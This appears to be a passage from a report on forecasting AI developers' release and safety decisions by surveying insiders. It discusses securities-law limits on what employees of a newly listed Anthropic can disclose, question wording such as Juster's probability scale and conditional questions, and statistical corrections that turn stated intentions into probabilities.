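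Fear of lawsuits also introduces a bias, because lawyers list everything that could go wrong, usually with "may" or "could" and no probability. A reader therefore cannot treat fifty listed risks as fifty forecasts. According to Tech Trenches, a technology newsletter critical of the company, Anthropic's October 2026 filing listed the pretraining delay as a risk to investors five weeks before the chief executive publicly presented it as a safety measure. The newsletter's author believed that Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement would carry legal risk, but pointed out that no outsider had seen the original date.

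Legal rules can also make a company say less than it knows. On 1 June, under a rule that restricts what a company may publish about a planned share sale, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing. It mentioned only "the option to go public" and gave no date or price. The shares were trading less than six months later, so a forecaster would have been wrong to read the cautious wording as hesitation.

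### What employees of a listed company can answer

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed what its employees can safely tell a researcher. American law forbids insiders to trade on material nonpublic information or to tip off others who might trade. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would very probably consider it important. The Supreme Court ruled in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A researcher who asks an employee for the percent chance of an undisclosed delay is therefore asking for one of the two factors that determine whether the delay is material.

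An undisclosed decision to cancel a flagship model would almost certainly be material at Anthropic, since the Claude models are its main source of income. The same decision might matter less to shareholders of Google's parent company, which has large businesses outside AI. A small change to a content filter probably would not be material at Anthropic.

Insiders can sometimes answer a survey legally. In Dirks v. SEC (1983), the Court held that an insider who passes on information is liable only if they do it for a personal benefit, such as money, a better reputation or the chance to make a gift to a friend who trades. An engineer who answers an unpaid academic survey may receive no such benefit. A researcher who pays for accuracy might provide one, which makes scoring rules and Prelec's method riskier at a listed company. Regulation FD bars a listed company and its senior officials from giving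 material information selectively to investors and market professionals. It does not normally cover an engineer who talks to an academic, but employment contracts and company trading policies usually forbid such disclosures.

Anonymity does not solve this problem, because the information is non-public no matter who supplied it. Averaging the answers may not solve it either. If 50 engineers put the chance of an undisclosed delay at 85 percent on average, that average could itself be material information, and a researcher who had promised to keep it confidential could not legally trade on it.

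The law against fraud also covers sales of private shares, so some of these limits applied before the listing. But a leaked answer is worth more when anybody can trade on it within seconds, and employees can now see daily how company news affects their savings. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 that day and closed at $97.17. A holding worth $1 million at the opening therefore lost about $129,000 by the close, far more than any reward a survey could offer.

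The employees who know most have the strongest reason to decline to answer, so the answers a researcher collects from Anthropic may come mainly from people with no confidential information to protect. Comparisons between companies may also be less reliable. OpenAI was still private in November 2026 and was reportedly considering a listing in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its staff might answer a question that Anthropic's staff skip, for reasons unrelated to either company's plans.

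### How asking changes what people do

Asking people whether they plan to do something can make them more likely to do it. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) compared American households that had answered a question about whether they intended to buy a car or a computer with similar households that had not. Over the next six months, 3.3 percent of the households that had answered bought a car, compared with 2.4 percent of the others. For computers, the figures were 4.5 and 3.8 percent. Repeated questioning made people who had little intention of buying less likely to buy.

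Surveys can exaggerate how well intentions predict behaviour. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) estimated by how much in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*. They had to estimate the intentions of people nobody had asked, so they first worked out how surveyed consumers' intentions depended on their personal details and past purchases. They then used that relationship to predict intentions for both the surveyed consumers and a comparable unsurveyed group, and checked how closely the predictions matched purchases in each group.

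The correlation between intentions and purchases was 58 percent higher among surveyed people than unsurveyed people across three studies, of a French online grocer and of American car and computer buyers, according to MarketingProfs' summary of the research. At the grocer, each extra point of predicted intention on a five-point scale was associated with €52.71 more profit from a surveyed customer and €23.95 more from an unsurveyed one. As in the earlier research, asking raised purchases among people who wanted to buy and lowered them among people who did not, so politeness towards the company cannot explain the result.

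If the average correlation of .53 that Sheppard and colleagues found were inflated to the same degree, it would be about .34 among people nobody had asked. In a group where half say yes and half later act, the share of those saying yes who go on to act would then fall from 76.5 to about 67 percent. A forecaster who surveys everyone whose behaviour matters can use the higher figure, because being asked has made those people more predictable. Applying that figure to people or companies outside the survey would be misleading.

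Later studies suggest that the average effect of asking is small. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016) pooled 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found that asking about a behaviour raised it by 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable acts. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016) estimated the average effect at 0.14 standard deviations in *The Question-Behaviour Effect*, and found smaller effects in better-controlled studies. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.14 means that the average person who answered a question did more of the behaviour than about 56 percent of those who did not answer one.

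Asking one engineer about a release probably has a negligible effect on it, since the engineer does not decide. Asking a team lead whether they will publish a test result could matter more, because publishing is fairly easy and makes the lead look good. Comparison with an unsurveyed control group would reveal the effect, but a single release has none. If there were enough smaller decisions, researchers could randomly choose which ones to ask about. Cowgill and Zitzewitz considered randomizing which of Google's targets had prediction markets, to see whether having a market changed a project's result. They gave up after calculating that there were too few suitable targets to detect anything but an implausibly large effect.

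### When rivals read the forecast

A published forecast can change the outcome even if answering the survey changed nobody's plans. Suppose a survey puts the chance of a pause at one developer at 60 percent, and that this would be correct if nobody saw it. Rivals who read it may speed up, so the developer would lose more ground by pausing and is less likely to do it. If every 10 points of published probability reduce the true chance by 4 points, the true chance is 0.6 − 0.4f, where f is the published forecast. Publishing 60 percent lowers the chance to 36 percent, whereas a forecast of about 43 percent would still be correct after everyone had reacted to it.

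Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions. To find it, a forecaster must know how strongly rivals react to the forecast, and nobody has measured this for AI developers. The reaction could also go the other way. A developer willing to pause only if others do might become more cautious after reading that a rival will probably pause.

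Forecasts about a company can also change its decisions. Google missed its target of hiring a senior executive for a new project six quarters in a row, and employees in its internal prediction market bet heavily that it would miss. At a company meeting, another senior executive joked about the unflattering odds, then explained that management had changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire that quarter. A forecast based on the market's earlier low odds would have been wrong, partly because managers had seen those odds and responded to them.

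## Wording the question

An honest engineer could tell one researcher "yes, we plan to release in March" and tell another that the chance of a March release is 55 percent, while believing the same thing both times, because the researchers asked different questions. Better wording can bring out more of what the engineer knows, though not facts they lack, and it takes almost no extra effort.

### Five ways to ask about the same release

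| Form | Example | What the answer gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | "Do you intend to release the model by 31 March?" | Whether there is a plan | The chance that the plan fails, and anything nobody has planned yet |
| Expectation | "Do you expect the company to release it by 31 March?" | Whether the chance seems high enough for a yes | How high the chance is |
| Five-point scale | "Definitely", "probably", "might", "probably not" or "definitely not" | A rough degree of confidence | The probability behind each word |
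| Juster's 11-point scale | From "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)" | A probability to about the nearest 10 points | Differences between small chances, such as 1 and 4 percent |
| Open percentage | "What is the percent chance that the company will release it by 31 March?" | Any probability from 0 to 100 percent | Whether "50" means even odds or "I have no idea" |

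Psychologists long used questions about intention and expectation interchangeably. Warshaw and Davis separated the two in *Disentangling behavioral intention (BI) and behavioral expectation (BE)* (working paper 1984, journal article 1985). They found that expectations predicted behaviour better, probably because an expectation can allow for a change of mind, a lack of time or an old habit. The review by Sheppard and colleagues found the same, with average correlations with behaviour of .57 for expectations and .49 for intentions.

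Respondents often blur intention and expectation. Davis and Warshaw (1992), in *What Do Intention Scales Measure?*, examined what 203 American students had meant by their answers on standard seven-point intention scales. The students had often reported what they expected to do. Rhodes and Matheson also conclude that such scales often capture expectation more than intention. A forecaster who hears "we intend to release in March" therefore cannot tell whether the speaker has already allowed for delays. It is safer to ask what the current plan is and then, separately, what the respondent thinks will happen. If an engineer answers "March" and then "May", the gap also indicates how far they trust the plan.

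### Juster's probability scale

The economist F. Thomas Juster hypothesized in *Anticipations and Purchases* (1964) that stated buying intentions are implicit probability judgments. His *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966) reports the results when interviewers asked for those probabilities directly.

Small changes in wording mattered a great deal. In one earlier trial, interviewers showed 97 households a "Plan-o-meter" that ran from 0 for "no plans at all" to 10 for definite plans, so a household with no plan to buy would presumably choose 0 even if it thought it might well buy. Answers bunched at the three labeled points, and the scale was no more informative than an ordinary question about intentions.

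Interviewers in a trial with 192 households near Detroit asked about chances instead. On the answer card, only the midpoint, 5, had a numerical label ("50-50"), while the other points had phrases such as "slightly better than even chance". Too many people chose 5, and interviewers sometimes suggested it to those who hesitated. For the main experiment, in July 1964, the researchers gave every point both a phrase and odds, such as "probable (7 in 10)", and the bunching at 5 disappeared.

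In that experiment, interviewers returned within days to households that had just answered a Census Bureau survey of buying intentions, so Juster could compare the two methods on the same people. The households bought 67 cars in the next six months.

| Households that had said | Share of the 67 purchases |
|---|---|
| They would definitely, probably or maybe buy within 12 months | 37% |
| The same, or "don't know" | 52% |
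| Their chance of buying within 6 months was above zero | 58% |
| Their chance of buying within 12 months was above zero | 73% |
| Their chance of buying within 24 months was above zero | 88% |

The 300 households that had reported no intention to buy made 32 of the purchases. The probability scale separated the likely buyers among them from the rest. The 180 that gave a zero chance for all three periods bought 8 cars, while the other 120 bought 24. Every household that had answered "don't know" about its intentions gave a probability. Juster found that probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying between households as intentions did. Once he knew a household's probability, knowing its stated intention did not help him predict whether it would buy.

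The advantage was much less clear among households that did plan to buy. The six-month probabilities they gave had little relation to whether they bought, perhaps because the groups were small and a strike had made new cars scarce. AI developers nearly always have a release planned, so the scale may be less useful for forecasting releases. It should help most with events that companies seldom plan, such as a pause, where one person who answers "no" may see a 2 percent chance and another a 25 percent chance.

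The probabilities were also too low on average, at 12 percent against a purchase rate of 17 percent. The Canadian telephone survey found the opposite, with people greatly overestimating their chance of completing a project, but its interviewers asked only about projects that people hoped to complete, while Juster's sample consisted mostly of people with no plans. Households with no plan to buy gave an average chance of about 6 percent, and 11 percent of them bought. Those with definite or probable plans gave about 57 percent, and 50 percent bought. By analogy, practitioners may overstate the chance of a planned release and understate the chance of an unplanned pause, so no single correction would suit both.

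According to Armstrong and colleagues, Day and co-authors concluded in 1991, from two New Zealand studies and earlier research, that Juster's scale predicted purchases substantially better than other intention scales. The scale worked less well for household appliances in Juster's own data. He suspected that a family with an 80 percent chance of buying one of four appliances might answer 8 out of 10 for each of the four, when the right answer was 2. The same problem arises when a developer has three candidate models for a single launch, so a researcher should first ask for the chance of any launch, then have the respondent divide 100 points among the candidates.

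### Whether people can answer in percentages

Economists began asking the public for percentages in the early 1990s. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) reports that people answered these questions as readily as verbal ones and used the whole scale, although sceptics had predicted that they would refuse or say only 0, 50 or 100. In one national survey, at least 95 percent typically answered when the event was a simple one. Answers were mostly in steps of 5 points, with finer steps near 0 and 100.

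Rounding answers to the nearest 5 percentage points does little harm, because it shifts each answer by at most 2.5 points and adds no more than 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 10 points adds up to 0.0025. Rounding matters more for rare events, since a respondent who rounds a 4 percent chance of a pause down to zero is reporting that a pause is impossible.

Answers of 50 percent are more troublesome. Manski found somewhat more of them than of 45 or 55, though not excessively many. Some respondents believe the chance is even, while others choose 50 because they do not know what to say. If an engineer believes that a release is 80 percent likely but says 50 to avoid thinking about it, the expected Brier score rises by 0.09, over a hundred times the largest increase that rounding to the nearest 5 can cause. An interviewer can follow up by asking whether the respondent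 thinks the two outcomes are equally likely or is simply unsure. It also helps to begin with a harmless practice question, as the national survey did by asking about the chance of rain the next day.

Verbal answers hide larger differences between respondents than rounded percentages do. In a small pilot before the 2000 American presidential election, Manski put verbal and percentage questions to 50 people. Ten said they would "probably" vote. Six of these put the chance at 100 percent and one at 40 percent. People who said "definitely" gave more consistent percentages, but these still went as low as 80 percent. Two engineers who say their company will "probably" publish its test results may therefore disagree considerably about how likely it is.

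People who can state a percentage may still be wrong. In 1994, working Americans judged their risk of losing a job fairly well on average, but put their chance of a burglary in the next year at about 16 percent. Only 3 to 5 percent reported one a year later. Such errors are easier to measure when people answer with a percentage than with a phrase like "fairly likely".

### Conditional questions

Even with a good scale, respondents' answers may depend on guesses about things they cannot see. An engineer may know how managers would react to a rival's launch but have no idea when the rival will launch. The main remedy is a conditional question. The researcher asks the insider what the company would do if a named event happened, and asks someone who knows more about the event how likely it is.

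Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a developer will release a model by 31 March. The second column of this invented example gives the chances estimated by outside forecasters, and the third gives those estimated by an engineer at the company.

| What happens first | Chance that it happens | Chance of release if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a similar model, and there is no serious incident | 30% | 90% | 27% |
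| Neither happens | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| A serious incident, whatever the rival does | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 61% |

Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a release at 61 percent. If asked only whether the release will happen, the engineer might truthfully say "yes, we plan to". A forecaster who took that answer as near certainty would be far too confident. Even a forecaster who knew that a yes only sets bounds on the probability would not get close to 61 percent.

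The forecaster can also update the estimate without going back to the engineer. If it becomes clear that no incident will occur, the chance of release rises to 55/70, or 79 percent. If outsiders put the chance of an incident at 50 percent, and the other two cases keep their relative odds, the chance of release falls to 49 percent.

Surveys of the public already use conditional questions. The survey that began with the weather also asked workers for their chance of losing their job, and then for their chance of finding an equally good one if they did. Manski reports average answers of 14.7 and 57 percent. A worker who gave those answers would be putting the chance of losing the job and not finding an equally good one at 6.3 percent (14.7 × 0.43). The same person answered both questions in that survey, and nobody appears to have tested dividing them between people inside and outside an AI developer.

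Conditional answers take longer to check. If there is an incident, the engineer's estimates of 90 and 70 percent can't be scored for that release. Ten releases spread evenly over three conditions would leave only three or four outcomes for each.

### Where conditional questions go wrong

The listed events never cover everything. A court order or the chief executive's departure could also stop the release, and an engineer who pictures a quiet quarter when told that "neither happens" will overlook them. Suppose an unlisted event has a 10 percent chance of occurring whenever there is no incident, and would cut the chance of release to 20 percent. The overall chance of release then falls from 61 to about 57 percent. Adding "or something else" to the list does not solve this. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start.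 When the researchers left out several major causes, people moved only a small part of the missing probability to "all other problems". Listing more events helps, but five yes-or-no events produce 32 combinations, so a researcher can realistically ask about only the two or three that matter most.

People also choose differently in hypothetical situations than in real ones. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and have measured it mostly by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they do pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) examined 28 such studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts of 1.35, although the ratio was far higher in some. Similarly, an executive who says they would delay a launch after a failed test doesn't face the consequences of delay when answering. If the test really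 fails, delaying may mean breaking a contract with a large customer.

Asking people how sure they are is a partial remedy. In *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias* (2008), Blumenschein and colleagues offered people with diabetes a pharmacist's help in managing it. Some had to pay if they accepted, while others were asked hypothetically, and more people accepted the hypothetical offer. Warning them about this tendency did not remove the difference, but counting only the hypothetical acceptances from people who were "definitely sure" did. This evidence applies less directly to an engineer predicting what managers would do, because the engineer is not making the choice. The engineer may still repeat the company's written policy as though managers would certainly follow it, so a researcher can ask what happened the last time a test failed.

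Respondents may also treat a condition as evidence of something else. Manski and his colleague Jeff Dominitz met this problem when they asked students what they would earn with and without a college degree. A student told to assume that they had chosen college might infer that they had turned out to be good at studying, and predict higher earnings for that reason. The researchers therefore avoided giving any reason why the student would end up with one level of schooling or the other.

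A forecaster often wants respondents to treat the condition in a question as evidence about what caused it. For example, a question might ask whether a company will release a model on schedule if it extends safety testing by six weeks. Suppose that tests go well 70 percent of the time, and that the company releases on schedule in 80 percent of cases when they go well and 30 percent when they go badly. Suppose too that it extends testing in 10 percent of the good cases and 80 percent of the bad ones, and that the extra weeks do not themselves affect the chance of releasing on schedule. If the company extends testing, there is then a 77 percent chance that the tests went badly and a 41 percent chance of a release on schedule. A respondent who assumes the extension happened for reasons unrelated to the tests, such as staffing, would answer 65 percent.

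Both answers are reasonable because they respond to different questions. A forecaster needs the 41 percent, which is the answer to "Suppose you learn that the company has extended testing." The respondent learns nothing about the company's results from "Suppose a regulator makes every developer test for six more weeks," so that wording suits someone who wants to know the effect of a rule.

### Obstacles, and what would change the answer

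Asking people to think about obstacles first has had mixed results in making their predictions more realistic. In the surveys by Poon and colleagues, rating obstacles beforehand did not significantly lower anybody's probabilities. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (Newby-Clark and colleagues, 2000) found that describing how a task could go badly hardly changed people's predicted finishing times.

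Two related exercises have worked better. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), Kruger and Evans found that people gave longer and more realistic estimates after listing the parts of a task. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident about general-knowledge questions when they wrote down a reason their chosen answer might be wrong. A project lead could therefore list the steps left before a launch and give one reason the date might slip. This takes a minute or two, but it may not remove the optimism.

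Asking "what would change your answer?" helps researchers choose which events to put in the conditional questions. A researcher might interview five employees before writing the main survey. If four mention a shortage of computing capacity and none mentions a rival, the survey should ask what the company would do if capacity ran short. Asking what would change an answer also helps identify respondents who have probably not thought much about it, such as one who says that nothing would change a release date eighteen months away.

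### Action, date and resolution criterion

Questions about intentions predict best when they match the behaviour that researchers later measure. The National Cancer Institute's *Description & Theoretical Background* lists the action, its target, the context and the time as the four things that should match. Somebody who intends to "drive safely" may or may not wear a seat belt, so a researcher predicting seat-belt use should ask whether people intend to wear one.

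The choice of date involves a trade-off. Respondents know more about the next two months than about the next two years, and the researcher can check their answers sooner. But a forecast that arrives a week before the decision may be too late to be useful. Juster also notes that the longer the period, the smaller the share of purchases made by people who had reported a plan, so questions about plans are less informative over long periods.

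Researchers can ask about several dates. In Juster's experiment, households' stated chances of buying within 24 months helped identify people who bought within six months but whom the six-month question had missed, many of whom had answered zero to it. A practitioner can give the chance that a model will come out by the end of March, June and December. Answers of 20, 55 and 80 percent imply a 35 percent chance of release in the second quarter and a 20 percent chance of no release that year. It is best to ask first for the earliest and latest plausible dates and use them to choose the others. Manski and Dominitz did this with income, partly because a figure the interviewer mentions can influence what respondents consider reasonable.

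The table shows how a researcher might improve a vague question about a safety decision in stages. Model X is invented.

| Question | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| "Will your company act responsibly if its next model is dangerous?" | Nearly everyone will say yes, each with their own idea of "responsibly" and "dangerous". |
| "Does your company intend to hold back its next model if the model is dangerous?" | It names an action, but the answer gives only a plan. |
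| "What is the percent chance that your company will hold back its next model if the model is dangerous?" | Without a date, nobody can say whether a company has held a model back or is merely late. |
| "Suppose your company announces by 1 March 2027 that Model X has reached the highest risk level in its safety framework. What is the percent chance that it will release Model X by 30 June 2027?" | "Release" could mean access for twenty selected customers, and the company could rewrite its framework before March. |
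| The same question, with these rules: "Use the framework as published today. Count Model X as released if anyone with a paid account can use it by the end of 30 June. Access for selected customers alone does not count. We will not score your answer if the company makes no such announcement." | The company decides whether to make the announcement. |

Anyone with an internet connection could settle the last version, but its precise wording excludes limited releases. A company that gave Model X only to a thousand large firms would count as not having released it, although much of the danger might already be present. A second question about limited access would cover that case. The condition is also evidence of what the company wants, because a company that wants to release Model X has a reason to judge that it falls just below the highest level. Respondents should therefore also give the chance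 of the announcement itself, and the chance of a release if there is no announcement.

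## Turning answers into a probability

Well-worded questions help respondents say what they believe, but their beliefs may still be too optimistic or out of date. A forecaster with a record of earlier answers and their outcomes can measure the correction needed. AI developers have made too few major decisions to leave much of a record, so the forecaster has to estimate the correction and check how much the forecast depends on that estimate.

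### Conversion rates and bias

The most direct correction uses each answer's conversion rate. In the 1964 survey that Juster analysed, 42 percent of the households that said they would "definitely" buy a car within six months bought one. The rate was 57 percent for "probably", 50 percent for "maybe", 27 percent for "don't know" and 11 percent for "no". Someone surveying similar households the next year could multiply the number giving each answer by its rate and add up the results to predict total purchases.

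In Juster's data, households that said they would "definitely" buy a car surprisingly bought less often than those that said "probably". This may well be due to chance, because only about a dozen households gave each answer. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Morwitz and Schmittlein, who found that forecasts could be improved by using one rate for everyone who intended to buy and another for everyone else. Merging Juster's "definitely" and "probably" groups gives 26 households, half of which bought a car.

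To calculate conversion rates, a researcher must follow up the same people. If only the totals are known, the researcher can subtract the error from last time:

share acting now = mean intention now − last period's bias

The bias is last period's mean intention minus the share who then acted. A third option is to multiply the current mean intention by the ratio of past actions to past intentions.

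These corrections can give different probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks 200 team leads at AI developers whether their teams will adopt a new internal model within six months, and 60 percent say yes. Of those 120 teams, 65 percent adopt it, as do 15 percent of the other 80, so the overall adoption rate is 45 percent. In the next survey, 75 percent of the leads say yes.

| Correction | Calculation | Forecast |
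|---|---|---|
| Conversion rates | 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 15% | 52.5% |
| Subtracting the bias | 75% − (60% − 45%) | 60% |
| Multiplying by the past ratio | 75% × 45/60 | 56% |

All three would have given the right answer for the previous survey. They differ in how they treat the additional 15 points of yes answers. Subtracting the bias assumes that each additional yes brings one more adopter, while the conversion rates imply that it brings half an adopter on average (65% − 15% = 50%). If the leads have only become more willing to say yes, the additional answers bring no adopters, and even 52.5 percent is too high.

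A rate measured for one decision may also be wrong for another. In *Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, Juster estimated that households that definitely intended to buy a television set had, on average, about a 20 percent chance of doing so, compared with about 30 percent for high-fidelity sets. By analogy, a forecaster should not apply a conversion rate for software updates to the release of a flagship model.

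### Corrections that go out of date

In Australia's official survey of business investment, firms report several times how much they expect to invest in a financial year. Once the year is over, statisticians divide actual spending by expected spending to get a realisation ratio. If firms have been spending $120 for every $100 they expected, a forecaster can multiply their latest plans by 1.2.

For some years the statisticians published projections based on the average ratio of the previous five years, but they stopped in 2009. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *The Application of Realisation Ratios to the Survey of New Capital Expenditure* (2009) explains that such an average reflects conditions about two and a half years earlier. It worked adequately when investment grew moderately but misled users at turning points. Mining companies had invested far more than they planned between 2004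 and 2007, and their high ratios were still raising the projections after the economy had weakened. Using only the latest year's ratio reduced the delay but did not remove it.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey* (2013) nevertheless found that, of the methods it compared, long-run average ratios gave the most accurate forecasts. These findings are compatible, because an average can do best over many years and still fail in the few when conditions change sharply. Forecasters of AI developers' decisions may often face such years.

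The Census Bureau's survey of AI use in American firms gives a more recent example. Firms' expectations in the winter of 2025–26 turned out about 1 point too high, but those of early April were too low. Subtracting the winter's bias from the April figure would have made the forecast worse. A forecaster could not have made this correction in April anyway, because the winter expectations could not be checked until the summer. With a six-month horizon, any correction has to come from a survey at least six months old.

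### What Morrison and Bemmaor added

In 1979 the marketing researcher Donald Morrison distinguished three reasons why stated intentions differ from purchases. People report their intentions with random error, so someone may choose 8 on a scale one day and 6 the next. Their true intentions can change after the survey, for example if their car breaks down. The average answer may also be systematically too high or too low, perhaps because respondents want to please the interviewer or because the economy changes.

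Morrison's model corrects for these in turn. In an invented example, the members of a group put their chance of buying a car at 30 percent on average. Random error accounts for 30 percent of the variation in their answers, 20 percent of them later change their minds, and the average answer is 10 points too high. In the model, anyone who changes their mind draws a new intention at random from those held in the group.

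| | Person who said 90% | Person who said 0% | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance | 90% | 0% | 30% |
| After correcting for random error | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| After allowing for changes of mind | 64% | 13% | 30% |
| After subtracting the bias | 54% | 3% | 20% |

Correcting for random error and changes of mind moves individual forecasts towards the group's average but leaves the average unchanged. A researcher forecasting total sales therefore needs to correct only for bias, while a forecast for one person requires all three corrections. Forecasting a decision at a single AI developer is like forecasting for one person, so a forecaster should usually move an insider's estimate of 90 percent towards the base rate, even if insiders are not too optimistic on average.

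The model implies a straight-line relationship between stated intentions and the chance of buying. Kalwani and Silk (1982) found in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* that a straight line suited durable goods, but packaged goods needed a line with a bend.

Morrison assumed that people who intend to buy are as likely to change their minds as people who don't. Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures*, dropped this assumption. If s₁ is the share of intenders who change their minds and s₀ the share of non-intenders who do, the forecast is:

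share who buy = mean true intention × [1 + (s₀ − s₁) × dispersion × share of true non-intenders]

Dispersion measures how much people differ in their chance of buying, from 0 if everybody has the same chance to 1 if everybody is certain either to buy or not to. When intenders and non-intenders change their minds at the same rate, the people who drop their plans and those who buy unexpectedly cancel out, and the forecast equals the mean true intention. Suppose this mean is 30 percent, 70 percent are true non-intenders, and dispersion is 0.5. If 40 percent of intenders but only 10 percent of non-intenders change their minds, the forecast falls to 0.3 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7), or about 27 percent.

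The formula also gives limits for a forecaster who knows neither rate. If s₀ − s₁ can be anything from −1 to 1, the share who buy in this example must lie between 19.5 and 40.5 percent. That range is 21 points wide, compared with 50 for Manski's limits, because Bemmaor assumes that people's chances follow a particular family of statistical curves, an assumption Manski does not make. In several data sets, Bemmaor found that the actual share of buyers was consistent with his limits.

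These models give the same forecast for everyone who chose the same answer. Sun and Morwitz added personal characteristics and later changes in circumstances, and predicted individual purchases of cars and computers more accurately than earlier models. They still needed an earlier sample of people whose intentions and purchases were known. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz's *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (2002) likewise found that stated intentions predicted purchases well when combined with other information about the buyer. For an AI release, the other information might include whether testing has finished and whether the company has reserved the computing capacity to serve customers.

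### Corrected intentions against past sales

Armstrong and colleagues, who found that intentions forecast sales better than past sales did, corrected the intentions in four ways:

- a separate conversion rate for each answer
- one rate for intenders and another for non-intenders
- average intention minus the previous period's bias, following Morrison
- Bemmaor's formula

The correction for each method came from the previous period. For car sales, the comparison forecast was no change. Wireless subscriptions had been growing by 10 to 20 percent in some series, so the comparison forecast there was that half of the past growth would continue.

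The French survey had 2,190 to 2,890 respondents each October, who answered questions about the next 14 months. The older American car survey had 4,000 to 12,000 respondents a year. They were asked about their plans for six months, but the researchers counted purchases over twelve. The wireless survey had 100 respondents at a time, who answered questions about each of four periods. The table shows each method's average error as a fraction of the error from assuming no change.

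| Data | Forecasts | Rate for each answer | Two rates | Average minus bias | Bemmaor's formula | Equal-weight combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1987–89 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| US cars, 1961–65 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| French cars | 10 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Wireless, 2 months | 24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Wireless, 3 or 4 months | 12 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
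| Wireless, 6 months | 8 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Wireless, 12 months | 4 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Every method beat the extrapolation of past sales, which scored 1.00 for cars and 0.96 or 0.97 for wireless service. The equal-weight combination reduced error by one-third, but most of that reduction came from using corrected intentions at all, since combining the methods reduced error by only about 5.5 percent compared with a typical single method. The gain could be small in practice. About 20 percent of the French sample bought a car in any given year, and the combination reduced the average error from 0.66 percentage points to about half a point.

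Bemmaor's formula equalled or beat the combination in every row, but Armstrong and colleagues had no reason to expect this beforehand. A forecaster who had chosen Morrison's method for French cars would have gained almost nothing over assuming no change, and combining the methods protects against such a bad choice. Several rows contain only three or four forecasts, so the ranking of the methods might not hold in new data.

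Lee, Elango and Schnaars's *The accuracy of the conference board's buying plans index* (1997) had found the opposite using 177 months of buying plans from the Conference Board, a business research group.

To find out why the two studies disagreed, Armstrong and colleagues applied one of their own methods to the data used by Lee and his co-authors. Extrapolation was still more accurate than intentions for all six series of car and house sales, with or without allowing for seasonal differences. They then applied the other team's method to their own data, and intentions were still more accurate. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data.

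They suspected that the problem was the Conference Board's question, which offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe", or its sample of about 3,000 households a month. That sample is small because few households buy a house or car in any half-year. The sales figures came from industry and government sources, so nobody could check whether the surveyed households had bought anything. This ruled out conversion rates and Bemmaor's formula, leaving only the average-minus-bias method.

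Armstrong and colleagues also considered whether answering the survey had made their respondents more predictable. For wireless service, they compared the forecasts with subscriptions in a separate sample and with a firm's market data, and the forecasts based on intentions were still more accurate. They could not explain the conflict with certainty and asked for more research.

Their warning about new products matters more for AI. All four methods need data on past behaviour, so the results do not show how well intentions predict sales of a product without a sales history. Market researchers sometimes borrow conversion rates from similar products or use industry norms. For AI releases, the closest figure may come from Google's internal prediction markets, which overstated the chance of finishing a project on time by 24 percentage points. But that figure is based on market prices rather than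 stated intentions, and most of the optimism had disappeared by the end of the sample.

### A forecast with little record

When there is little record, a forecaster can start from a base rate and ask how much more often insiders say yes before events that happen than before events that don't. Bayes' rule combines these quantities:

P(event | yes) = b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the base rate, h is how often insiders say yes when the event later happens, and f is how often they say yes when it doesn't. Suppose developers have released comparable models in the announced quarter 30 percent of the time. The forecaster guesses that insiders say yes 80 percent of the time when the release happens that quarter and 25 percent of the time when it doesn't. If insiders say yes, the chance of a release that quarter is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 58 percent, and if they say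 no, it is about 10 percent.

The base rate of 30 percent is equivalent to odds of 0.43 to 1. A yes multiplies the odds by 80/25, or 3.2, which gives 1.37 to 1. This ratio determines how much a yes changes the forecast. If employees say yes 95 percent of the time whatever happens, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 30 percent.

Since the two rates are guesses, the forecaster should check how the result changes when they vary. The base rate in this table is always 30 percent.

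| Insiders say yes before events that happen | Yes before 10% of events that don't happen | Yes before 25% | Yes before 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 51% | 34% |
| 80% | 77% | 58% | 41% |
| 95% | 80% | 62% | 45% |

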